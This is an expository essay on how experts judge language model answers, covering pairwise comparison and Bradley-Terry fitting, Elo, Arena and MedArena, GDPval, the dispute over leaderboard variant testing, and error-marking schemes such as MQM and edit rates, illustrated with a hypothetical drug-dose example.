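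Thurstone also described how a judge in a generous mood sees more merit than usual in both specimens, which tends not to change their order. The same reasoning applies to lasting differences between reviewers. If one pharmacist scores two answers 2 and 3, and a more lenient colleague scores them 4 and 5, they disagree about both scores but agree about which answer is better. However, comparison can distort judgement, because an unusually fine specimen can make its neighbour look worse than it would alone. Thurstone expected this effect to be slight for complex things like handwriting.

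The argument about qualities that experts can't list has been prominent in education. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement*, recount that in 2004 Pollitt first proposed comparison as an alternative to exam marking. He argued that adding up many "micro-judgements" tends to favour reliability over validity. Two examiners might agree on every point in a mark scheme and still miss what makes one essay better than another. The experts who grade GDPval's office work also consider structure, style and relevance, not only correctness. A rubric could include "has a professional structure", but the reviewer would still have to make the same overall judgement to apply that criterion.

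Comparison also has no maximum score. Once the best models meet nearly every criterion in a rubric, their scores become nearly the same, but a reviewer can still prefer one answer to another. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that they could replace GDPval's human-made work with the output of ever stronger models and continue measuring. None of this proves that experts detect quality better by comparing answers. Yang and colleagues tested that claim directly with lawyers in *JudgmentBench*.

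### The choices on offer

Thurstone's method allowed no "equal" verdicts. This prevents reviewers from avoiding hard cases, but it also records an arbitrary choice between two equally good answers as a preference. Arena and MedArena offer four choices: A, B, a tie, or neither answer is good. Some platforms also ask how strong the preference is, for example "slightly better" or "much better". This separates a mild preference about layout from a strong one about a doubled dose. However, reviewers then have to agree on what "much" means, and differences in how people use a scale were one reason to avoid ratings.

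Ties also complicate the win rate, the share of comparisons that one side wins. Suppose a model wins 40 of 100 comparisons, ties 25 and loses 35. Its win rate is 40% if ties count as non-wins, 52.5% if each tie counts as half a win, and 53.3% if the analyst drops ties. Its rate of wins plus ties is 65%. For this reason, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, shows GDPval's wins separately from its wins plus ties. On MedArena, eight of the ten ranked models have win rates below 50%, probably because ties and votes for neither answer count as non-wins for both sides.

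### How choices become strengths

A table of win rates would reward a model for meeting weak opponents. The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, takes the opponents into account. It gives each language model i a positive strength wᵢ and assumes that the odds of i beating j are wᵢ to wⱼ. A model with a strength of 3 should therefore beat a model with a strength of 1 three times for every loss. The probability of a win is

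P(i beats j) = wᵢ ÷ (wᵢ + wⱼ)

Analysts usually replace w with exp(s), so that only the difference between two strengths matters. Dividing the top and bottom by exp(sᵢ) then gives the standard form:

P(i beats j) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

Equal strengths give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Thurstone's approach uses the normal distribution and gives a very similar curve.

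Suppose pharmacists compare models A, B and C, ten times for each pair. A beats B 7 times, B beats C 6 times, and A beats C 8 times, so A has 15 wins in total, B has 9 and C has 6. The analyst sets B's strength to 0, because only differences matter, and looks for the strengths of A and C that make these results most probable. At that point, each model's expected number of wins equals its actual number:

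10 × P(A beats B) + 10 × P(A beats C) = 15

10 × P(C beats B) + 10 × P(C beats A) = 6

Software adjusts the strengths until both equations hold, which happens at about 0.89 for A and −0.44 for C.

| Pair | Observed wins | Gap in strength | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 70% | 0.89 | 71% |
| B against C | 60% | 0.44 | 61% |
| A against C | 80% | 1.33 | 79% |

The fit is slightly off for every pair because the three results aren't quite consistent. A's record against B alone implies a gap of 0.847, and B's record against C alone implies 0.405, which add up to a gap of 1.25 between A and C. A's record against C implies 1.39, and the fitted gap of 1.33 falls between these two estimates.

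Thirty comparisons also leave a lot of uncertainty. By the usual approximation, the 95% confidence interval for A's lead over B runs from about −0.2 to 2.0, so the pharmacists haven't established that A is better than B. The interval for A's lead over C, about 0.2 to 2.5, excludes zero. LMArena, as Arena was called in 2025, publishes such intervals beside its scores and shows the resulting ties in rank.

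*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) explains that public leaderboards use a larger scale, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of about 10 to 1. A leads B by about 155 points on that scale. The size of a gap matters more than the order. In *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), a test of ideas for marketing, the models' strengths ranged only from −0.27 to 0.18. The top model would beat the bottom one in about 61% of comparisons, so a company that chose the bottom model for its price would lose little.

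Chatbot Arena originally used Elo ratings, which come from chess and change after every contest:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K scales each change in rating. Wu and colleagues calculated Elo ratings for MedArena with K = 4 and a starting rating of 1,000. If two models have equal ratings, the winner gains 2 points and the loser loses 2. Elo ratings can differ when the same votes are processed in a different order, whereas a Bradley-Terry fit uses all the votes at once and ignores their order. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024), in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, add that sequential ratings never converge to the true strengths, while the Bradley-Terry fit does if such strengths exist. Sequential updating is better suited to chess players, whose skill changes, than to a fixed version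 of a language model.

Elo's small steps also keep a model with few votes close to its starting rating. On MedArena, Gemini 1.5 Flash had an ordinary-looking Elo rating of 979, eighth of ten, but a Bradley-Terry rating of 810, which put it last. The Bradley-Terry interval ran from 576 to 951, so the model's exact position was very uncertain.

### Choosing which answers to compare

Twelve models make 66 possible pairs, but 564 essays make 158,766. A Bradley-Terry fit doesn't need a comparison of every pair, because results for A against B and B against C also provide information about A against C. But the comparisons must connect all the items, directly or through other items. If medical models were compared only with medical models, and general models only with general ones, no calculation could place the two groups on one scale.

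Random pairing wastes some of the experts' time on comparisons with an obvious winner, such as an excellent answer against a terrible one. Adaptive pairing uses the results so far to match answers of similar quality. Whitehouse and Pollitt had 23 teachers and examiners compare 564 geography essays in this way and reported a reliability of 0.97, meaning that an estimated 97% of the variation in the final scores reflected real differences between the essays.

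Reliability figures from adaptive comparative judgment can be far too high. Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can produce a reliability above 0.8 from random data. Suppose 16 essays are equally good and the judges toss a coin for each comparison. The eight winners of the first round are paired with each other, then the four winners of the second, and so on. After four rounds, one essay has four wins, all against essays that had won every earlier comparison. A Bradley-Terry fit treats wins over apparently strong opponents as evidence of greater strength. The lucky essays are rarely compared with the unlucky ones again, so few results correct the error. The scores spread out, and the reliability formula treats much of that spread as real differences in quality.

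A platform could check whether an adaptive ranking is reliable by asking a second group of experts to judge separately chosen pairs and comparing the two rankings.

### Professional work in GDPval

GDPval compares models with people. Its full set has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in nine sectors of the US economy. OpenAI published 220 of these tasks, five per occupation, and used them for its expert comparisons. A typical task took a professional about seven hours, and the result might be a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a legal document.

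Professionals from each occupation ranked the unlabelled work and explained their ranking in writing. Each language model attempted every task three times and three graders judged each attempt, which makes nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. Each comparison took more than an hour, so Patwardhan and colleagues needed roughly 2,000 hours of professional time for every model. A grader's first look at a task took 109 minutes on average.

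The written explanations justified some of this expense because they showed what to fix, which a win rate alone can't do. When the team grouped them, it found that Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they failed to follow instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. OpenAI then wrote instructions that made GPT-5 check the appearance of its files, and its win rate rose by five percentage points.

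Two experts agreed 71% of the time, counting it as half an agreement when one called a tie and the other a win or a loss. Graders who picked only wins and losses at random would reach 50%, and graders who picked at random among wins, ties and losses would reach 56%. So the experts did better than chance but often disagreed. They agreed most about the weakest models, whose work is easiest to tell apart from a professional's. Agreement may therefore fall as models improve, even if the graders are just as careful.

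Blinding matters more in GDPval than in a comparison between two models, because graders who recognise the human's work may have strong views about whether a machine should win, while they may not care which company made a model. Grok tends to name itself in its answers, which makes this bias possible, and it's impossible to tell from the published results how often it occurred.

### Clinicians' questions on MedArena

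MedArena, by Wu and colleagues, uses questions from daily practice but lacks GDPval's fixed tasks and long gradings. Of its 357 users, 62% had at least five years of licensed experience. Users spent a median of 55 seconds and an average of two and a half minutes on each pair of answers. About a fifth of the conversations had more than one turn, and in those a single vote covered the whole exchange.

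Clinicians' own questions are realistic, but clinicians often ask them because they don't know the answer. A cardiologist who asks about a rare skin disease may judge whether an answer is clear and detailed but not whether it is right. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians could prefer a persuasive answer that is wrong.

The reasons clinicians gave fit this concern but don't prove it. Clinicians cited depth and detail in about a third of the 153 written reasons, and accuracy in about a fifth. The paper's abstract says that they cited depth and clarity more often than accuracy. That is true of depth and clarity combined, but accuracy came second in the detailed results, ahead of clarity alone. Clinicians may also mention accuracy less because both answers are accurate, so they have to choose on other grounds.

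The experts' reasons varied with the task. Depth accounted for 75% of the reasons given on paperwork and practical questions, while clarity accounted for 60% of those given on questions about communicating with patients. This supports letting experts decide what counts, because one set of weights wouldn't suit both kinds of question.

### Adjusting for style

Formatting might also win votes without making an answer more useful. MedArena's developers therefore added five style terms to the Bradley-Terry model:

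P(i beats j) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ + b₁x₁ + … + b₅x₅)))

Each x is the difference between the two answers on one feature (length, headings, lists, bold text or citations). The developers divided most of these differences by the two answers' total. For example, if one answer has 12 bold phrases and the other has 4, the difference is (12 − 4) ÷ 16 = 0.5. They then rescaled the results so that 1 represents one standard deviation. Each b measures how strongly that feature is associated with votes. The fit estimates the b values and the models' strengths together.

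Bold text had a coefficient of 0.63 and lists had a coefficient of −0.40. If two models were equally strong, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text would win about 65% of the time, and an answer with one standard deviation more lists would win about 40% of the time. The coefficients for length, citations and headings were small and not statistically significant.

Preferred answers had a median of 4,386 characters, against 3,804 for the others, but length had almost no effect once the statistical model included the other features. This doesn't show that clinicians are indifferent to length, because longer answers may also contain more bold text or come from stronger language models, and the statistical model can't cleanly separate features that occur together.

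Adjusting for style changed which model came first but left the broad order mostly the same, and the adjusted and unadjusted ratings had a correlation of 0.96. The adjustment changes a model's rating only if its answers are consistently more or less formatted than its opponents', and even then the changes were modest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained the most, rising from 882 to 932, but stayed ninth of ten in the published table. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking lost 46 points and fell from first to third because the leaders were so close, and Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place.

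Arena uses the same approach for its style-controlled leaderboard, and *DSArena* (2026), a comparison site for data analysis, also adjusts for an answer's position on the screen. These adjusted rankings estimate what people would prefer if all answers looked alike, which helps developers compare content. But if bold text helps a doctor find a dose quickly, the adjustment removes credit for something that makes the answer better.

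### When a ranking is not enough

A hospital can't set a pass mark from Bradley-Terry strengths because the scale has no fixed zero. Adding 5 to every strength leaves all the predicted win rates unchanged. When both answers give a dangerous dose, a vote for the less dangerous one still raises its model's score. A "both bad" option helps if analysts report those votes separately.

Including work of known quality, as GDPval does with work by professionals, anchors the scale. But a comparison doesn't show whether a model lost to a professional by a little or by a lot. To find out, Patwardhan and colleagues had to return to a rating scale, which other experts used to review a sample of GPT-5's losses. About 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", for work such as a wrong diagnosis, and about a quarter were "bad". The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", and in 23% of the ratings the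 experts judged the model's work to be better.

A ranking also assumes that the reviewers' combined preferences fit a single order. Suppose one reviewer ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each reviewer is consistent, but A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. The Bradley-Terry model gives all three answers the same strength and predicts ties, although every reviewer prefers one answer in each pair. Thurstone warned that the method was unsafe for a group divided by prejudices about particular features of a specimen.

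Analysts can check for this problem by comparing the fitted probabilities with the observed win rates for each pair. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) offers a ranking method that does not depend on the Bradley-Terry formula. Ranking models separately for each group of experts is simpler but needs many more votes. MedArena lists Gemini 2.5 Pro as the best model for neurology based on 8 wins in 13 comparisons, which are far too few to guide a neurologist's choice.

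Scores also depend on which models, questions and voters are included. If users ask harder questions in June than in January, a model retired in January has faced only the easier ones. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Chatbot Arena had effectively retired 205 of 243 public models without notice, but officially listed only 47 as retired. They argue that such removals can make the remaining comparisons unrepresentative or leave no chain of comparisons linking old models to new ones.

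### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Leaderboard positions now matter commercially. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026. The main dispute over the public ranking began a year earlier, when Singh and colleagues reported that some developers could privately test many unreleased versions of a model and publish only the best. They counted 27 private variants from Meta before the release of its Llama 4 models. Several of the critics disclosed that they worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

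Luck affects every score, so the highest of several scores will usually be too high. To show this, the team secretly submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

Arena replied that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so their scores didn't really differ. This is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who publishes the higher-scoring copy still gains 17 points and four places from noise.

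Arena's operators replied more convincingly about the size and duration of the advantage. They estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, which would shrink to nothing as new votes arrived. The critics' larger figures came from a simulation, and the operators objected that the critics had chosen its amount of variation arbitrarily. The critics' paper also reports the result inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another.

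However, fresh votes remove only the luck. A developer can also use private tests to find the version that best suits Arena's voters, and that advantage lasts. Arena considers this a benefit because it helps developers identify their best models. But people who downloaded the ordinary Llama 4 model weren't getting the one that voters had liked. In April 2025, Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was a version customised for human preference, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced.

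The two sides also disagreed about access. Arena said that any developer could test multiple variants, capacity permitting, and that its policy had been public since March 2024. LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran the site, had described preview testing with both commercial and open-source developers. But Arena also promised to state explicitly that everyone could test multiple variants, which suggests the earlier policy hadn't made this clear.

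Another argument was about how much data open models received. Arena objected to a figure of 8.8%, saying that the true share was 40.9%. Most of the difference comes from how "open" is defined. Singh and colleagues attribute 8.9% of the data to fully open-source models and another 29.7% to open-weight models, which anyone can download but whose makers don't release everything used to build them. The two shares add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

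The critics' concern about unequal exposure is harder to dismiss. On some days a single Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of comparisons, while the highest share for the small developer Reka was 3.3%. Arena said it showed the best models more often to improve the experience for users. Extra votes give a developer more examples of what voters ask, though they don't in themselves raise a score. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, training on Arena data raised a model's win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena pointed out that a language model, not people, judged that test, so the gain may not carry over to the live site.

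Arena has since changed some of its rules. Under its April 2026 policy, public models typically have an equal chance of selection, with some adjustments, and a public list records every retired model. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a model tested before release keeps a preliminary score until it has enough fresh votes. Developers may still test several variants, and Arena gives them the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to limit the number of variants, for example to three at a time, and to publish every score permanently. A hospital that runs its own comparison can adopt both rules with little effort by listing the exact model versions before the first vote and reporting the results for all of them.

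## The case for having experts mark and correct the answer

A pharmacist who changes "500 mg" to "250 mg" in an answer about quellarin shows where the error is and what the right dose is, which neither a score nor a vote does. Supporters of correction add that the amount of correction measures how far an answer was from acceptable, and that developers can use the corrected text to help train the next model.

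Much of the method comes from machine translation, where a sentence can have many good translations and no single correct one. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) argue that anyone who scores or ranks translations is already noticing errors, at least implicitly. Reviewers should therefore list the errors, so that others can calculate whatever score they need. In *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024) argue that choosing between two equally flawed answers does little to improve a model, whereas an editor can correct the flaws in one of them.

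### Marks, labels, comments and rewrites

A pharmacist who finds the doubled dose can record it in several ways, and each leaves something out.

| Record | Entry for "Take 500 mg twice daily with food" | What an analyst still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Marked span | "500 mg" | What is wrong with it, and how badly |
| Labelled error | "500 mg", dosing error, major | The right dose |
| Free comment | "Twice the recommended dose" | How to count it alongside other comments |
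| Full rewrite | "Take 250 mg twice daily with food" | Why the pharmacist changed it, and whether it mattered |

Platforms can collect more than one kind of feedback. Pearmut, the translation platform by Zouhar and Kocmi, supports comment boxes, rewriting, and error marks with or without categories.

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested how much more detailed feedback helps a model to repair an answer. They took answers by OpenAI's o3 to difficult questions in programming, maths and logic, had another model plant an error in each, and asked a small model to revise them. The small model fixed 49% of the errors with no feedback, 60% when told only that the answer was wrong, 66% when given a description of the error, and 81% when given instructions for fixing it. A larger model fixed 86% with no feedback and 96% with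 instructions. Models wrote the feedback and judged the repairs, so experts' comments might help more or less than this. Still, the small model fixed more errors as the feedback became more detailed, as supporters of correction would expect.

### Counting the edits

One way to turn a rewrite into a number is to count the changes. Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006), in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*, had editors correct machine translations until they were fluent and had the right meaning. Software then looked for the smallest number of edits that would turn the original into the corrected version. Inserting, deleting or replacing a word costs one edit, and so does moving a phrase of any length. The result is the human-targeted translation edit rate, or HTER:

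HTER = number of edits ÷ average number of words in the reference translations

The formula uses the length of existing, independent reference translations. If it used the length of the correction instead, an editor could lower the rate by writing more.

Snover and colleagues had four editors correct two systems' translations of 100 Arabic sentences. The edit rate correlated at 0.63 with the average of two judges' quality scores, while the judges' scores correlated with each other at only 0.48. The researchers concluded that people should evaluate translations by correcting them and counting the errors, not by giving subjective scores.

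That result came from only 200 translations by one very good system and one poor one, and such a wide gap in quality makes a high correlation easier to get. Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2016), in *Is all that Glitters in Machine Translation Quality Estimation really Gold?*, repeated the test on nine language pairs with 131 systems and at least 15 ratings of each translation. The correlations ranged from 0.54 to 0.78. So the edit rate follows quality, but loosely enough that it can be badly wrong about single sentences.

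In the quellarin example, if the reference is the guideline's own sentence, "Take 250 mg twice daily with food", it has seven words, leaving out the full stop, which the original method would count. Correcting "500" to "250" takes one edit, so the rate is 1 ÷ 7 = 0.14. If a model instead gave the right dose in the guideline's words, and a pharmacist who prefers plain instructions changed the sentence to "Take 250 mg at breakfast and dinner", that would replace four words, and the rate would be 4 ÷ 7 = 0.57. The harmless change of style would have four times the edit rate of the error that doubles a patient's dose.

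### Adding severity

No method of counting words will fix this, because the harm depends on what the words mean to a patient, so the reviewer has to record the harm separately. Translators do so with Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework for classifying errors from two European research projects. In the version that Freitag and colleagues used, professional translators highlighted each error, gave it a category, such as accuracy or style, and chose a severity. Each error added penalty points.

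| Error | Penalty points |
|---|---|
| Text too garbled to mark individual errors | 25 |
| Major error | 5 |
| Minor error | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Neutral remark (a matter of taste) | 0 |

These weights now correctly penalize the doubled dose more than the change to "breakfast and dinner". The answer loses 5 points for the dose and at most 1 for the change in wording, or none if the pharmacist admits it was a matter of taste.

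The gap between minor and major errors is still too small for medicine, since five clumsy phrases lose as many points as a doubled dose. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it best balanced a stable ranking with the ability to tell systems apart. That is a sensible statistical reason, but it doesn't account for harm. They also dropped a higher "critical" level because its meaning often depends on context and they expected raters to apply it subjectively. Other versions keep a top level, with 10 points for critical errors in *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) and a default of 25 for the most severe level in the MQM guide *Preliminary Stage*. A hospital knows its context, so it has much less reason to leave the level out.

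Freitag and colleagues applied their scheme to ten sets of translations in each of two language pairs, English to German and Chinese to English. Three professionals marked every segment (a sentence or short passage). The resulting rankings differed sharply from an earlier public ranking. For example, one of the English–German sets was a human translation that linguists had deliberately paraphrased as heavily as possible. It came last of ten in the earlier ratings, by researchers and translators, but third when ranked by error marks, behind only the two other human translations. Freitag and colleagues suggest that having to point to an error keeps raters from penalizing unusual wording.

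The study's own data suggest another explanation. A separate group of professional translators rated each segment from 0 to 6, without marking errors, and also put the paraphrase third. Their ranking of all the systems was nearly the same as the one from the error marks, so the use of professionals seems to explain most of the result. The two methods agreed much less on individual segments, and a developer looking for faults needs results at that level.

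### Marking errors without classifying them

MQM requires reviewers trained in its categories. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) drops the categories. Reviewers highlight each problem, label it minor or major, and then score the whole segment from 0 to 100 with their marks still in view. They use a special tag for missing content, since there are no words to highlight. A pharmacist could use this tag for an answer that never mentions food.

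In a test on English-to-German translations, the typical reviewer took 34 seconds per segment with this simpler method and 49 seconds with MQM. Both methods put 94.9% of system pairs in the same order as an earlier, more thorough MQM campaign. Reviewers agreed with each other more when they used the simpler method, though the MQM figure compares two teams that used different software. Kocmi and colleagues write that reviewers who repeated the task after two months were more consistent on every measure when they used the simpler method. The paper's table shows one exception, a rank correlation of 0.149 against 0.207 for MQM.

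The reviewers' own scores were more useful than penalty points calculated from their marks, because they agreed more closely with the thorough campaign, both on single segments and on the ranking of systems. One reason is that points grow with length. A text with two major errors gets 10 points, and the same text repeated twice gets 20, although its quality hasn't changed. Another is that a single grammar mistake can affect two words and get two marks. This result weakens the case for replacing scoring with marking. In this method, the marks mostly serve to make the reviewer look closely before giving a score.

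Even then, reviewers leave some errors unmarked. Kocmi and colleagues replaced part of some translations with random words, so that one sentence ended in "squirrels tense". Reviewers marked the nonsense in only 56% of cases with the simpler method and 76% with MQM. They usually gave these translations lower scores, so many of them had probably noticed the nonsense but not bothered to mark it. The absence of a mark is therefore weak evidence that a passage is sound.

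### Marks on reports and on pairs of answers

Marking has since spread from translations to longer work. *Deep Research Comparator* (2025) describes a platform for judging deep research agents, which are programs that search the web over many steps and then write a report. As on Arena, the user asks a question and votes between two answers, here reports from two unnamed agents. The user can also watch the agents' steps as they happen and give a thumbs up or down to any step, or to any text they highlight in a report.

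In a trial, 17 students and industry researchers asked three agents 176 questions. They cast 1,281 votes on steps and 593 on highlighted text. GPT Researcher won the comparison of reports but had the lowest share of approving votes on its steps, 75% against about 90% for the other two. Its step messages were often abstract or nearly empty, so users may have been voting on the messages rather than the research behind them.

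The votes on highlighted text look more informative. The published table seems to have two headings swapped, because the counts under "text span" match the percentages for steps. With the headings corrected, users approved of 89% of the highlighted passages from GPT Researcher, 90% of those from Perplexity's agent and 79% of those from the third agent, which also came last in the comparison of reports. But users chose what to highlight, so an agent will look better than it is if its users mostly highlight good passages. The developer also can't tell from a thumbs down whether the claim was false, irrelevant or badly worded.

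CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, also asked annotators for reasons. The annotators read two answers to a question about a document, highlighted what they liked and disliked in each, ticked reasons from a list, and then chose the better answer. On average, they marked 4.7 disliked passages and 0.5 liked ones per answer. This took 455 seconds per pair, against 419 seconds for a choice alone. Marking adds little time because annotators spend most of it reading.

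Agreement was moderate on the choices, with a kappa of 0.47, and negligible on the exact passages and reasons. Exact matching overstates the disagreement about passages. If one pharmacist highlights "500" and another highlights "500 mg", they have found the same error but are counted as disagreeing. When reviewers decide where each highlight starts and ends, the measure of agreement should allow for partial overlap, and *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses a version of Krippendorff's alpha designed for this. CH-Wang and colleagues also point out that nobody had asked the annotators to mark everything, so leaving a passage unmarked doesn't mean that an annotator would reject someone else's mark. This is a fair defence of using the marks as training material but a weak one of using them as a measurement, since the number of marks then depends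 on how thorough each reviewer chose to be.

### Corrections as training data

A correction gives a developer two versions of one answer and good reason to think the later one is better. CH-Wang and colleagues had the original model, a small one from Meta's Llama family, rewrite each disliked passage in turn, then trained it to prefer each new version to the one before. When people compared models on 40 held-out prompts, the model trained on these steps reached an Elo rating of 1,634, against 1,465 for one trained only on choices between pairs of answers. The 95% interval for the gap runs from 4 to 247 points, so it is fairly certain that the first model did better, but not by how much. Because a model did the rewriting, the results don't show what experts' own corrections would have achieved.

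Marks can also help a model correct itself without retraining. The pilot study *Prompting Large Language Models with Human Error Markings for Self-Correcting Machine Translation* (2024) found that a model treated its own translations as correct and did not follow instructions to fix them. With people's error marks in the prompt, it made twice as many edits to the marked words, and nearly 70% of the edits were right. About 30% were wrong, which is a reason to have someone check such corrections before software applies them to medical advice.

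People did the editing in the largest of these collections. *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes data that the chipmaker NVIDIA gathered from more than 7,000 people in over 80 countries. Those who worked on science and programming needed a relevant degree or work experience. Three to five people commented on each answer in 50 to 250 words, and the team kept the comments of the three who agreed most about how helpful it was. A separate group then edited the answer to address the comments and summarized their changes. The team left out answers that most reviewers found perfect, because they had nothing to fix, and those that most found useless, because they needed a complete rewrite. The training set has 14,461 edited answers.

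Many early edits went wrong because editors ignored the comments and changed whatever they disliked. Those edits shortened answers by 122 characters on average, while later edits that followed the comments lengthened them by 33. Wang and colleagues suspect that editors were also saving effort, since deleting is easier than writing. They had the answers edited again and used 3,274 pairs of bad and good edits to train a model to tell the difference. NVIDIA then combined three models, one to draft, one to comment and one to edit. In March 2025 the system scored 92.7 on Arena Hard, an automated test, compared with 90.4 for OpenAI's o1-preview. The system also generated many drafts per question, so editing was not the only reason for its score.

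Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu wanted expert taste, so they hired 18 professional writers to edit 1,057 paragraphs of fiction and literary non-fiction generated by three models. The writers made 8,035 edits, between seven and eight per paragraph, and sorted them into seven categories, including clichés and unnecessary explanation. In one example from *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025), the writer broke up long strings of clauses and changed "darting" to "darted". Chakrabarty and colleagues then had experts compare versions, and the experts tended to prefer the writers' edits to a model's edits, and a model's edits to the untouched text. These preferences provide evidence, beyond the writers' own judgment, that the edits improved the text.

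### When the expert can't improve the answer

OpenAI ran a similar check on physicians as part of HealthBench. Physicians wrote the best replies they could to the benchmark's conversations, and a model grader scored the replies against the usual rubrics. Physicians who were given replies from OpenAI's September 2024 models scored higher than those models alone. Physicians who were given replies from the April 2025 models did not, on average, improve on them. Physicians who worked without AI replies scored below the models.

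Experts' rewrites are useful as training targets only if they improve on the model's answers, and models have become much stronger since April 2025. But the result is based on scores from HealthBench's rubrics, which missed most of the dose errors that Farrow and colleagues planted. A physician who corrected a dose from 500 mg to 250 mg would often have gained no points, and one who cut a rambling paragraph might have lost points for details in it. Physicians also don't normally write long replies to strangers' questions. The experiment is good evidence against paying physicians to rewrite whole answers from strong models, but much weaker evidence about whether they can still find and fix a single dangerous sentence.

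### Different editors, fluent drafts and time

Experts also differ in how much they change and how harshly they mark. The four editors in the study by Snover and colleagues had average edit rates between 30% and 36%. Among the Chinese–English raters of Freitag and colleagues, the strictest gave 79% more penalty points than the most lenient. Whole teams can differ far more. On the same translations, one MQM team marked 0.53 errors per segment and another marked 3.37, a difference that Kocmi and colleagues attribute mainly to the people involved.

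Freitag and colleagues reduced the problem by having each rater mark all ten versions of the same documents, so that a strict rater was strict with every system. This makes the ranking of systems more reliable, but it doesn't help a hospital that wants to reject any answer with more than 5 penalty points, because whether an answer is rejected would still depend on which pharmacist marked it.

Platforms can also tell editors how much to change. Graham and colleagues asked their editors to make as few changes as possible, which discourages rewriting for taste. This instruction also helps when more than one correction is right. An answer could be corrected to "Take 250 mg twice daily with food" or "Take 250 mg at breakfast and dinner", so it would be unfair to measure its distance from only one of them. An editor who makes the fewest changes produces the acceptable version closest to the original.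 When Snover and colleagues measured against such versions instead of the nearest of four independent translations, the edit rate fell from 49.6% to 33.5%, which means about a third of the apparent error was only different wording.

The same instruction may make editors too lenient towards a fluent draft. Snover and colleagues had other people check the corrected sentences without seeing the machine's version, and the checkers changed another 0.63 words per sentence on average. The first editors had typically erred in the machine's favour. Most of what they missed was small, such as a wrong tense, and they had been trying to keep their edits few, so the draft's fluency may not have been the cause. But a missed "500" is an equally small change on the page, so a platform that asks for minimal edits should have somebody check the facts without seeing the draft. Pearmut can also fill in error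 marks before the reviewer starts, and the reviewer may accept those too readily as well.

Correcting answers is also slow. The editors needed three to seven minutes per sentence, and at that rate a medical answer of 20 sentences would take between one hour and two hours and twenty minutes. Marking is far quicker, but Freitag and colleagues estimated that a reliable ranking needed 951 segment ratings per system for English to German and 3,720 for Chinese to English. A platform can save time by having experts mark everything and rewrite only the major errors. A second expert can then compare the two versions without knowing which is the original, as the judges of the writers' edits did with whole paragraphs. For the quellarin answer, the first pharmacist would type three digits, and the second would only need to look up the dose.

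## Which form of judgement best detects differences in quality

Suppose one group of pharmacists scores two answers about quellarin with a rubric and rates the first higher, while another group compares the same answers and prefers the second. A supporter of rubrics could conclude that the second group was swayed by good style, and a supporter of comparison could conclude that the rubric left out something important. The verdicts alone can't show who is right, because a rubric defines quality as meeting its criteria and a comparison defines it as whatever experts prefer. Anyone who uses one method to check the other is assuming that the checking method defines quality correctly.

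### Three ways to test a method

According to Yang and colleagues, researchers have tried three ways to address this problem. The easiest is to measure how much reviewers agree. A method that gives a different result with every reviewer can't be detecting much of the difference in quality, but reviewers who share a bias, such as a taste for long answers, will also agree.

A stronger test uses an outside criterion, such as a known correct answer. If one quellarin answer gives the right dose and the other gives double, the better method more often ranks the right dose first. Researchers in mathematics education have checked comparative judgement against ordinary exam marks, but most professional work has no such criterion.

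Researchers can also create answers that differ in quality and check which method recovers the intended order. Google's team did this by withholding patients' test results from a model. If the answers meant to be worse aren't actually worse, a method's failure to separate them doesn't count against it.

Much of the older evidence concerns agreement. Yang and colleagues summarise studies of essay marking, which suggest that comparison is more reliable than rubrics for complex work and takes less mental effort. However, rubrics can also produce high agreement, and adaptive pairing can inflate the reliability figures for comparison. In political and social research, *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) cites 2017 work by Carlson and Montgomery in which scores derived from comparisons were more reliable than experts' direct ratings. It adds that studies using one method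 often do not properly test it against the other.

### JudgmentBench

Yang and colleagues deliberately created answers that differed in quality. They used 30 tasks from BigLaw Bench, a private collection owned by Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers. Sixteen tasks concern business transactions, such as summarising a credit agreement, and 14 concern litigation, such as finding weaknesses in a motion. Legal experts wrote a rubric of 2 to 26 criteria for each task, and other experts reviewed it.

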